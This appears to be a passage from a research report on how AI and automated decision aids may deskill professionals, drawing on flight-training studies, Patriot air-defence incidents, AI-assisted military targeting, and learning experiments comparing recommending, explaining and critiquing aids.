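(The figures for session 1 cover only the people who finished. Volz's thesis gives 73%, 75% and 78%.)

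This is close to the comparison that defines the skilling effect λ. Subtracting the slide-rule group's final score from the tablet group's gives a λ of 37 − 50 = −13 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, with a rough confidence interval of −33 to +7.

Taking the first session into account makes the result look stronger. The tablet group's score fell by 40 points and the slide-rule group's by 20, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.045). But the tablet group started 7 points higher, perhaps by luck, in which case part of its larger fall is regression to the mean. The best estimate of the loss is probably between 13 and 20 points.

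In the last session, the tablet group also took longer than the slide-rule group (about 10 minutes against 7) and rated the work as more demanding (5.7 against 2.6 on a 20-point scale). Both differences were significant. The tablet group was both slower and less accurate, so it hadn't traded accuracy for speed.

Volz concludes that using the tablet did not give people the practice they needed. The scores on the second attempt with the slide rule support this, falling from 53% after two weeks to 45% after four and 37% after eight. The decline looks like ordinary forgetting, which suggests that the tablet sessions contributed little. To confirm this, she would have needed another group that had no sessions for eight weeks. If that group had scored 20%, for example, the tablet would have preserved some of the skill.

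These numbers may not apply to professionals. As in many studies of skill decay, the participants had only just learned the task, and even the group that kept practising lost 17 points within two weeks. The students may also have partly forgotten how to use the slide rule, a skill that matters little to someone who would never use one.

The tablet was also a limited aid. Students followed written instructions to enter the numbers, and it did the calculation. Unlike the planning systems in some experiments discussed later, it did not propose a route or assess the weather. It supplied an answer, as a recommending aid does, but like a calculator it left students little to judge.

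### Can people check what they can no longer calculate?

Before the experiment, Volz interviewed six pilots about flight planning. They preferred to let a computer do the exact calculations while they estimated roughly what the result should be. If the two didn't match, they looked for a wrong input. They thought novices often fail to notice such errors, and that pilots should learn the calculations by hand first because this develops a feel for plausible numbers.

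The pilots believed that the skill of checking an answer depends on the skill of producing one. If they are right, someone who stops calculating may eventually get worse at spotting a computer's mistakes too, so professionals may not be able to move safely from producing answers to checking them. Volz did not test this belief. She could have done so by showing the students finished flight plans in the last session, some with errors, and counting how many errors each group caught.

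Automation may also weaken pilots' ability to read unprocessed flight information. In *The Effect of Electronic Flight Bags in Flight Training*, student and private pilots who had trained with electronic flight bags, which display flight information digitally, answered questions about preparing a flight. Half used the device and half used traditional documents. The group without the device trailed the other least in decisions about the weather and most in interpreting notices to airmen, the heavily abbreviated warnings about things like closed runways. Since everyone had trained with the device, the gap may reflect skills they never acquired, or the device may just make the notices easier to read.

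### How far the cockpit resembles an analyst's desk

A pilot can let the autopilot fly for hours without deciding anything, whereas an analyst using a recommending aid has to accept or reject each proposal. This should give the analyst more practice at judging answers. It might also help the analyst keep some skill at producing them, if Casner and colleagues are right about the benefits of following along.

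However, the skills that held up best in the cockpit were manual, and these have no real equivalent in an analyst's work. The relevant losses are in mental skills: keeping track of a changing situation, finding out why two sources disagree, and collecting and combining information. Newer cockpit aids take over more of this mental work. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, describes a system for pilots who fly alone and have to choose another airport after a failure. It would gather and combine the data for them, which makes it much more like an analyst's aid than an autopilot is.

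Another important difference is that pilots get feedback sooner than analysts. A pilot who drifts off the approach path sees a needle move within seconds, so she can tell that she is out of practice and correct herself. An analyst may learn only months later, or never, that an assessment was wrong. Volz deliberately gave her students no feedback either, and the group that kept using the slide rule stayed at about 50% for the last four sessions. Their unaided practice may have stopped the decline, but it didn't bring back what they had lost. The same might happen to analysts who occasionally work without their aid, unless someone tells them which answers were wrong.

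## What could target developers and intelligence analysts lose?

Target developers and intelligence analysts could lose the ability to work out what a place is, and why it matters, without first seeing a computer's suggestion. The evidence that this happens is indirect. In 2003, US air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting an automated system too much, but their training was so thin that many may never have learned the skills they lacked. Recent reporting on AI in US targeting describes how people work with the software but doesn't cover what they can still do without it.

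### How an analyst builds a target

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes the work in detail. The 230-page manual became public that November, as Aftergood reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016). The military may have changed details since then.

Suppose a commander wants to cut off an armed group's supply of rockets. Under the 2016 procedure, an analyst first studies the whole supply system to learn how the rockets arrive, who moves them and where they have to stop on the way. This tells her what sort of place to look for. She finds a walled compound outside a town, where lorries load before dawn, nominates it as a possible target and opens an electronic folder for it.

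The folder needs the compound's location and function, and a description that distinguishes it from similar places nearby. The description can include "patterns of life", meaning who comes and goes and when. She has to explain what the compound does for the group, which parts of it are essential, and what would happen if it stopped working, including how long the group would take to recover and how it might react. She also lists her sources, any obvious risk to civilians, and any intelligence that would be lost in a strike.

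Other intelligence agencies may then vet the folder to check whether the evidence is accurate and supports the analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend vetting for riskier targets, such as those in cities, but don't require it for all targets. Every candidate has to pass validation, in which a board normally checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

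Most of the early steps depend on generative skill and the last two on evaluative skill. Software that nominates targets takes over mainly generative work.

| Step | Main skill | What changes if software nominates the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the supply system | Generative | The analyst can skip this, or fit it to the compound afterwards |
| Find the compound | Generative | The software does it |
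| Establish what it is and does | Generative | She starts from the software's label, such as "rocket store" |
| Explain what a strike would achieve | Generative | She still does this, unless the software also ranks targets by importance |
| Record sources and gaps | Both | She can list what the software used, but may not know what it lacked |
| Vet the folder | Evaluative | Other agencies check a case that began with the software's answer |
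| Validate the target | Evaluative | The board's task stays the same |

The software also changes the direction of her reasoning. Instead of working from the commander's aim to the supply system and then to the compound, she starts with the compound and must find out afterwards whether it matters.

### Bakeries, missing guards and early mornings

Lorries that load before dawn could be carrying rockets or bread. An analyst who thinks of both possibilities can look for evidence that separates them, such as flour deliveries or the same round of shops every morning. If an AI aid has already labelled the site a rocket store, she is more likely to check whether the evidence fits that label. Loading before dawn does fit it, but would also fit a bakery.

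She also has to notice what is missing. A rocket store would probably have guards, and this compound has none. Software can highlight a lorry, but she could easily overlook the lack of guards unless she has already thought about what a rocket store should look like.

The analyst also needs to know what ordinary life looks like in the area. A street full of people at four in the morning might seem suspicious in most months but be normal during Ramadan, when many families eat before dawn. Analysts presumably learn this partly by watching places where nothing important happens. That is the work a commander would most like to hand to software, so the analyst could lose her sense of what is normal, as could a radiologist who no longer reads ordinary X-rays.

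The paperwork might not show that she had stopped doing any of this. The vetting agencies see one description of each target and one account of its function, so a folder that began with three rival explanations can look the same as one that began with a label. The form has a field for "Intelligence Gaps", but vetting doesn't require it. If she finds no risk to civilians, she records that she has identified none "at this time", which is also what she would write if she had barely looked.

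Analysts who never nominate a target also need these skills, including thinking of rival explanations and noticing what is missing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the methods of target development as identical to those defence intelligence organisations use for all-source analysis, which combines evidence from imagery, intercepted communications, informants and other sources.

### Patriot crews in 2003

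Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system have worked with automated recommendations for decades. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats and an operator authorises each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) bases *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years of work with the system, much of it as an army psychologist.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq brought down friendly aircraft. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and one of them fired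 and shot down a US Navy F-18.

Three people died in the two incidents, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The paper blames automation bias, which it traces to the Army's choices. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, likewise concludes that the crews did what they had learned to do. It reports that the Army's researchers recommended giving operators more effective control and re-examining how much expertise the job demands.

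Neither incident is good evidence of deskilling. Hawley explains that after 1991 the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less, so many of the operators in 2003 probably had little skill to lose. Never-skilling describes this better. The immediate mistake in the F-18 incident was about what the launchers would do in automatic mode, which has little to do with telling an aircraft from a missile.

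Hawley warns that operators may lose proficiency as they get less hands-on practice, but his example is airline pilots. His warning therefore adds little to the cockpit studies as evidence that skill fades.

Hawley's observations about the years after 2003 are more useful. The Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and routine reassignments still moved people on before they became truly proficient. In tests of software upgrades, crews kept making the same sort of mistake, especially when something unexpected happened. Hawley describes people trained by rote drills as "brittle", the word engineers use for software that fails in unfamiliar situations.

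A target developer who learns mainly to fill in the folder correctly could become brittle in the same way. She might process a hundred ordinary nominations without trouble and then fail to notice that one nominated target is a bakery. But Hawley gives no test scores, so we can't tell how large the problem was or whether crews with a less automated system would have done better. He had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so his explanation isn't just hindsight, but it is still one expert's judgement.

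Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS, a US Navy system with similar automatic functions. The Navy puts more weight on human decisions. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Yet in 1988 the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

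One disaster can't establish which approach is safer, but the Vincennes shows that people who practise a task by hand can still fail at it under stress, including by rejecting a correct answer.

### Accepting targets at speed

Software now does much more of target developers' work. The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, one of the project's products, and that the system was supporting operations against Iran.

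According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are the system's capacity, not the number of targets people reviewed or struck, but they suggest how hard it would be to review every target carefully. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts and 5,000 would fill about 104.

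Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had chosen them. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics made a similar complaint about speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

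The US military's position is that commanders always make the final decision, but this doesn't determine how well anyone has examined the evidence by the time a target reaches them. A commander can make a real decision about a target folder and still have no way of knowing that the analyst never considered whether the target might be a bakery.

The targeter's story may be an example of automation bias, though the software could have been right every time he clicked. It can't show deskilling, because nobody tested whether he could still find targets alone. But it weakens the hopeful argument that users of recommending aids at least get plenty of practice in judging answers. Someone who clicks "accept" without knowing the reasons for a recommendation gets little such practice, so evaluative skill could fade along with generative skill.

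Results in the field are also weak evidence about skill. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI to its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. But civilian harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order and where, so analysts' skills could have stayed the same.

### Moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the idea of deskilling to moral judgement. She draws on Aristotle's view that people learn to act wisely through practice, much as they learn a craft. If machines take over decisions that require this judgement, soldiers have fewer chances to develop or maintain it. Her term "moral deskilling" covers people who never develop the skill as well as those who lose it.

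Target developers might get their practice at judging harm to civilians from small tasks. An analyst who has to describe the risk to civilians herself may watch a compound for a morning and see children crossing the yard on their way to school. If software writes the description and she approves it, she may never picture those children. She would still know the rule against excessive harm, but she would have less practice at recognising when it matters.

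This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement. It assumes that targeting work teaches people to judge well. Repeated exposure could instead make some analysts callous, and doing less of the work might then not harm their judgement. Researchers would find it hard to settle this with a test, because thoughtful people disagree about the right answers in difficult cases.

### Comparing analysts with endoscopists and pilots

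Analysts may well lose more skill than endoscopists, because software that nominates targets does some of the interpretation as well as the search. Pilots had the most trouble with this kind of mental work. Most of the other differences between the two groups matter mainly because they would make a loss of skill harder to detect.

Target analysts get less feedback on their skills than clinicians do. A hospital can see that an endoscopist's detection rate has fallen, even if the cause is unclear. Nobody knows how many rocket stores exist, so there is no comparable rate to show that an analyst has started to overlook them. A strike provides some information, but a photograph of a ruined building may not show what was inside. If everyone wrongly believes that a compound was a rocket store, destroying it looks like a success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that poor target development can skew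 the damage assessment after a strike.

Poor feedback could also make unaided practice less useful and so make skill loss more likely. But analysts got poor feedback before the software arrived, so some experienced analysts may have had less skill to lose than one would expect from their years in the job.

In deliberate planning, where there is time to build a full folder, a target developer also handles far fewer and more varied cases than an endoscopist. One target might be a bridge and the next a terrorist group's accountant. If she meets a particular kind of target twice a year and the software handles it both times, she gets no practice with that kind.

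Small numbers of developers and folders also make a decline hard to prove. Suppose experts could agree on which folders were sound, and 80% were sound among those from developers who had never used the software, compared with 70% among those from developers who had. Researchers would need about 290 folders from each group, all prepared without the software, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if developers' abilities varied widely. If each developer prepared one folder a week, six developers in each group would take almost a year to produce that many.

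The military already tests one targeting skill, measuring target coordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) required anyone who does this to be certified and to keep demonstrating their proficiency. Examiners can easily mark such a test because they can compare each answer with a known position. An analyst's explanation of what a compound is for would be harder to mark, though examiners could use old cases in which the compound's purpose later became known.

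An analyst who rotates to another post after two years has less time to lose skill through using the software. But her replacement may learn the job with the software from the start, so a unit can lose a skill even if no individual does. If a third of the staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have served, only about 30% of those who worked without the software will remain after three years, and 13% after five. Rotation also makes the loss harder to detect, because few people stay long enough to be tested before and after using the software, and eventually nobody remembers how well the unit used to do.

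An analyst may also need her unaided skill in much worse conditions than a doctor does. When a hospital's program fails, the staff can slow down or call in colleagues. A targeting unit might lose its software because an enemy has attacked the network, just when commanders want targets most urgently. Skill loss would then do more harm, though it is no more likely to occur, and a test in a quiet room could make analysts look better prepared than they are.

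Target developers and intelligence analysts may also lose access to their old tools. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the military's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. An analyst who remembers how to build a target without Maven might need programs that her unit no longer runs.

An enemy could also leave the software running and try to deceive it. The armed group might move its rockets in bread vans, or park military lorries outside a bakery to draw a strike that would embarrass its opponent. With no outage, the analyst might not realize that she needed to work the case out for herself. Endoscopists don't face opponents trying to deceive their software, so we can't learn from studies of them how people cope with this.

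## Does the form of the help decide what people can do without it?

In short experiments, people learned more from help that left the decision to them than from help that included an answer. The differences were modest, and asking people to answer before they saw the AI's answer didn't reliably help them learn more. Most participants were beginners at the task, so the results are better evidence about people failing to develop a skill ("never-skilling") than about experts losing one.

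### A fact instead of an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight such facts, with different meals each time. The first question tested what they already knew, the second gave them a chance to learn the fact, and the third tested what they had learned.

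The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different form of help from a simulated AI that was always right. In one, the AI gave the answer together with the fact. In another, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and the fact, and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the fact and had to work out the answer themselves.

Participants also answered some questions without AI. On some of these they learned only whether they were right, and on others they also read the fact. Each participant experienced every condition, with facts assigned to conditions at random. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so someone who went from half right to three-quarters right would score 0.5.

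All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while they had it, but people clearly learned only when the AI gave them a fact without an answer. In that case they scored 0.34 for learning, compared with 0.14 (*p* = 0.0007), and a replication supported the same conclusion. People who saw both the AI's answer and the fact scored 0.21, about the same as people who only found out whether they were right (0.19). Answering before seeing the AI's help didn't improve learning either (0.12 compared with 0.16).

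Gajos and Mamykina didn't test the forms of help directly against each other. A rough comparison between the first and last experiments gives a *p* of about 0.02, but most participants in the first were unpaid volunteers and most in the last were paid. Payment probably doesn't explain the difference, because the replication used only volunteers. The screen design might explain it, because green arrows pointed to the fact in the last experiment and to the AI's answer in the others.

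It is surprising that answering before seeing the AI's advice didn't help participants learn, because people tend to remember more when they produce an answer themselves (the generation effect). Participants did learn when they answered without AI and then read the same fact (0.35). The main difference was that they also found out for certain whether they had been right. The AI's advice came with a warning that it was sometimes wrong, so they may have treated it as a second opinion to accept or reject without much thought. A radiologist who writes her report before seeing the program's finding is in a similar position, because she can't be certain from that finding whether she was right.

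The idea of leaving out the answer came from research on navigation. Gajos and Mamykina describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues that compared a map showing people their location with a map that also had arrows for each turn. People found their way equally well with both, but they learned more without the arrows.

### Comparing the AI's choice with another

An aid may also be able to give its answer and still teach. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants answered five questions alone, 14 in a randomly assigned condition, and then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14.

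An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for the AI's choice, which was pilates for Natalie. A contrastive explanation named an alternative and covered only the differences. For example, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The alternative was the exercise that a model predicted most people would choose, a random exercise, or the participant's own choice. In the last case, participants had to answer before they saw any advice.

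In the final test, people who had worked without AI got 32% right, and those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%. Those who had seen contrastive explanations got 41% if the alternative was random, 43% if it was the participant's own choice and 47% if it was the predicted one. The 8-point difference between the predicted alternative and ordinary explanations is statistically significant, at 0.35 standard deviations (0.11–0.60), but it amounts to less than half a question out of five.

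The version based on the participant's own choice is the closest to a critiquing aid, although it also supplied the AI's answer. Its lead over ordinary explanations could easily be due to chance (0.16 standard deviations, −0.08 to 0.40). People who used it felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast before deciding. These feelings were unrelated to how much they had learned, but might make professionals less willing to use such an aid.

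No form of explanation helped people resist the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who used it chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice about as often as the others.

Comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable than comparisons between forms of AI help. The researchers excluded some people for careless answers after assigning them to groups, and they applied one criterion, accuracy below 20%, only to people with AI. Judging by the statistical tests, about 87 people remained in the no-AI group, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the other groups.

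### What people learn without the aid

Every group with AI in that experiment scored higher unaided than the group without it. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, found the opposite. They had 291 people make 60 investment decisions each, using the opinions of four experts. The state of the economy determined which experts were reliable, and participants could work out the pattern because they saw the outcome after every decision. For the first 30 decisions, 149 randomly chosen participants also saw a computer model's prediction, which was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the predictions without warning.

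People with the predictions made the best choice 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the comparison group, which had none. Over the last 30 decisions, when nobody had predictions, the people who had previously had them made the best choice 61.9% of the time, and the comparison group 65.1%. The skilling effect λ is therefore −3.2 percentage points. That is about a third of the 9.5 points the comparison group had gained since its first five decisions, when it made the best choice 55.6% of the time.

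Bauer and colleagues treated all 8,730 decisions as independent when they tested this difference, which gives an interval of about 1 to 5 points. The real uncertainty is larger because each person made 30 of the decisions. The gap was nearly 5 points just after the predictions stopped, then narrowed unevenly to about 2 points by the end.

The participants didn't get better at judging the model's predictions either. They overruled it less and less often, even when it was wrong. This is further evidence against the idea that people who review an aid's answers at least get better at evaluating them.

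About 18 people saw a wrong prediction on their first decision. They overruled the model more often afterwards, and once it was removed they did as well as the comparison group (65.4%). The sample is too small to settle the question, but chance determined who saw the early mistake, so this is better evidence than comparing people who chose to trust the model with people who didn't.

The two experiments may disagree because they differed in how much people could learn without AI. Bauer and colleagues told everyone the outcome of every decision. In the exercise experiment, the no-AI group barely improved, from 31% during practice to 32% in the final test, apparently because nobody told them which answers were right, so almost any sensible explanation would have taught them something.

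A trainee radiologist whose supervisor checks every report is more like the investors, while a target developer who rarely finds out what was inside a building is more like the people choosing exercises without feedback. The target developer might still learn from an aid that explains its recommendations, provided the explanations are sound.

### More explanation and more control

Explanations can also leave people knowing less. *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems* (Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments with recommending aids. In one, 526 people chose films to watch, and in the other, 529 people played a game in which three diners split the bill equally and each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. Some participants had a plain recommender, while others had one with explanations, controls for adjusting it, deliberate errors,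 or a combination of these. Everyone took a quiz on films or on the game before and after.

Compared with the plain recommender, adding controls lowered the later quiz score by about half a standard deviation in both experiments. Adding explanations lowered it by 0.46 standard deviations in the game and 0.30 with films, though the film result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these features make an aid seem more competent, so people rely on it more and think less for themselves. But errors lowered scores too, even though they should make an aid seem less competent.

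Other explanations are at least as plausible. People who could adjust the film recommender used it more, so they may have seen a narrower range of films and formed a wrong idea of the rest. In the game, the plain recommender started recommending the best dish early and kept doing so, which may have made the right strategy easy to learn.

The researchers also measured every effect against the same plain-recommender group, which probably had only about 66 people in the film experiment. If that group improved by luck, every added feature would look harmful, although similar results in both experiments make this less likely. Neither experiment had a group without a recommender, so we can't tell whether the plain recommender was better than no help.

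### Chatbots that answer and chatbots that teach

A language model can give an answer, a hint or a critique, depending on its instructions and what the user asks for. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Some students practised with a largely unrestricted assistant, some with a tutor that followed teachers' guidance, and some without AI. AI improved students' work during practice, but those who had used the unrestricted assistant did worse than the no-AI group in a later exam taken without AI. The tutor's safeguards reduced this loss but didn't produce a gain over practising without AI.

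This is the most direct evidence that an answer-giving chatbot can leave people less able than a more restrained one. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, students with the unrestricted assistant didn't realise that their later performance had suffered.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* summarises two more experiments with similar results. In an experiment with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension improved performance at first but made people less persistent and worse at working without it afterwards. Shen and Tamkin found that AI help with programming can weaken people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Some participants used the AI in ways that kept them thinking, and their learning did not suffer, but they may have been more motivated or more able to begin with.

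AI access doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly assigned some of them access to ordinary AI tools. Students with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The result might have been different if the skill tested had been writing.

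The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The students apparently chose how to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics students a chatbot and a tool that reviewed their proofs. Students who used the proof reviewer more did better in the final exam, but this result has the same weakness, because nobody assigned them to use it more.

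### Letting people choose how much help to take

An alternative to restricting an aid is to influence what people ask of it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle study, researchers randomly assigned 124 people to solve puzzles for 20 minutes with no AI, with AI at a penalty of 0.1 points per request, or with AI at a penalty of 0.18. Each puzzle was worth one point, and each request revealed the position of one of its six objects.

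People who could get help cheaply asked for it about twice as often as those who paid more (6.7 requests compared with 3.3), though even this difference could be due to chance. When everyone later worked alone, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. From the first unaided phase to the last, the number of objects the cheap-help group placed correctly per minute rose by 0.63 less than the no-AI group's, with a rough interval from 1.6 less to 0.3 more. That interval includes zero, so the randomised comparison is only weak evidence that cheap help did harm.

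Once the researchers allowed for initial ability, people who thought for longer before asking for help improved slightly more, but the number of requests didn't predict improvement. Asking after ten minutes of effort may be better than asking after ten seconds, but people who persist may also learn faster for other reasons.

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports a larger experiment in which 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

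| Practice condition | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Correct in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback on its use | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with a reward for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

After each problem, the feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and gave them something to notice about their understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help. The reward scheme gave 10 points for a correct answer reached without AI or with guidance only, and 1 point if the person had requested the complete answer.

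Across the four AI groups, people who received feedback scored about 5 or 6 points higher on the test than those who didn't. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.51 times as high (interval 0.98 to 2.33). The researchers call this significant because they had planned a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03). A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. The reward had no clear effect on test scores, and people who received only the reward scored lowest.

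People who got feedback scored about as well as the no-AI group, but it isn't clear that AI alone had lowered scores. People with AI alone scored only 3 points lower, with a rough interval from 11 points lower to 5 higher. The gap may have been small partly because the assistant didn't volunteer answers, and fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for a complete answer. By comparison, 61% of people in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

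People who requested complete answers more often did worse in the test, but they had also been less confident in their ability from the start. The researchers adjusted for confidence but didn't test anyone's fraction skills beforehand, so the people who requested more answers may already have been weaker at fractions.

### The comparisons together

In the table, a positive difference means people did better unaided after the first form of help than after the second. The units vary by row, so the sizes of the differences can't be compared between rows.

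| Experiment | Comparison | People | Later unaided difference (95% interval where available) | Who chose the form of help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | Answer and fact, or correctness feedback only | 251 | +0.02 of possible improvement; not significant | Researchers |
| Gajos and Mamykina | Own answer first, then AI's answer and fact, or correctness feedback only | 268 | −0.04; not significant | Researchers |
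| Gajos and Mamykina | Fact only, or correctness feedback only | 221 | +0.20 (*p* = 0.0007) | Researchers |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Contrast with predicted choice, or ordinary explanation | About 263 | +0.35 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.60) | Researchers |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Contrast with own choice, or ordinary explanation | About 270 | +0.16 standard deviations (−0.08 to 0.40) | Researchers |
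| Bauer and colleagues | Predictions, or no aid | 291 | −3.2 points (roughly −5 to −1, probably too narrow) | Researchers |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, films | Recommender with controls, or plain | 526 in all | −0.53 standard deviations (−0.86 to −0.20) | Researchers |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, game | Recommender with controls, or plain | 529 in all | −0.56 standard deviations (−0.95 to −0.18) | Researchers |
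| Bastani and colleagues | Unrestricted assistant, or no AI | High-school students | Lower; a guarded tutor reduced the loss | Researchers |
| Liu and colleagues | AI help, or none | 1,222 in all | Lower | Researchers set access; users chose what to ask |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI help with programming, or none | – | Lower | Researchers set access; users chose what to ask |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI access, or none | Undergraduates | Higher, with a smaller gain after a week | Researchers set access; users chose how to use it |
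| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Cheap help, or no AI | 85 | −0.63 objects a minute in improvement (roughly −1.6 to +0.3) | Researchers set the price; users chose how much |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | AI only, or no AI | 283 | Odds ratio 0.80 (0.42 to 1.51) | Researchers set access; users chose what to ask |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Feedback on AI use, or no feedback | 558 | Odds ratio 1.51 (0.98 to 2.33) | Researchers set the feedback; users chose what to ask |

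The evidence that the form of help matters is strongest in experiments where researchers assigned the form, such as those on mathematics and choosing exercises. People choosing exercises learned most from an aid that gave its answer along with a well-chosen contrast, so recommendations don't always do harm. The evidence also doesn't support a simple rule that people learn more if they answer first.

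### From beginners to experts

Most of these experiments were short. The nutrition quiz took about six minutes and the investment task about half an hour. Participants were mostly learning something new, and few had a professional skill to lose. The fraction experiment is a partial exception, because adults who learned fractions at school were probably brushing up on an old skill.

Most of the researchers also tested people immediately. Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that immediate tests can mislead, because the difference between tutoring and having AI do the writing was clearer after a week. A form of help that looks no better on the day could still leave people able to do more without it a month later, or an early advantage could vanish.

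Experts might respond differently. Gajos and Mamykina suggest they may think harder about an AI's advice when the decision is important and within their own field. But experts also use an aid long enough to form habits and miss practice, and a half-hour experiment can't reproduce that. Bauer and colleagues cite Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' case study of accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only when they lost the software that had automated part of their work. This is closer to deskilling, but the study doesn't compare different forms of help.

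The experiments are therefore most relevant to newcomers, such as an analyst who has never built a target without software. Instead of labelling a compound a rocket store, the software could show her that lorries load there before dawn and leave her to work out why. In the nutrition quiz one fact settled the answer, but lorries loading before dawn could also mean that the compound is a bakery. None of these experiments shows whether a beginner would learn to rule that out or just guess.

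## Would a critiquing aid preserve skill better than a recommending one?

A critiquing aid probably preserves skill better than a recommending one, because its users still have to work out a solution to every case. But researchers who tested such designs on professionals measured how well people worked with the software, not how well they worked without it months later. The benefit seems to depend largely on whether people keep trying as hard once they know a program will check their work.

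### How a critiquing aid works

Irandoust traces the word "critic", meaning a program that criticises people's solutions, to Miller in 1986. Miller's program, ATTENDING, criticised anaesthetists' plans. It broke a plan into goals and subgoals, then evaluated each one from the top down, using its own solution generator.

Suppose an anaesthetist plans to give a general anaesthetic to a patient who has just eaten, and to keep him breathing through a face mask. A critiquing program would first check whether a general anaesthetic makes sense, then how she plans to start it, then how she plans to protect his airway. It might object only to the mask, since a patient with a full stomach can vomit and inhale the contents. She would then get a comment on one part of her own plan instead of a different plan.

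A critiquing aid needs a model of how an expert would do the task, a model of the errors to look for, and ways to detect those errors and report them to the user. If it compares the user's solution with its own, it also needs a threshold for how large a difference must be before it comments. With a low threshold, it will criticise many harmless differences.

A critic for target development could work like this:

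1. The analyst writes in a draft nomination that a walled compound is a rocket store. Her reasons are that lorries load there before dawn and that an informant mentioned rockets in the area.
2. The program splits the draft into separate claims and links each one to the evidence she cited.
3. It applies rules, such as that every claim needs a source and that the draft must address any evidence against it.
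4. It compares the draft with its own assessment, which rates a bakery as more likely.
5. It displays two comments: the informant did not name this compound, and the draft doesn't explain why a rocket store would have no guards.
6. She looks again, finds flour deliveries in older images and withdraws the nomination. She could also have kept it and recorded her reasons.

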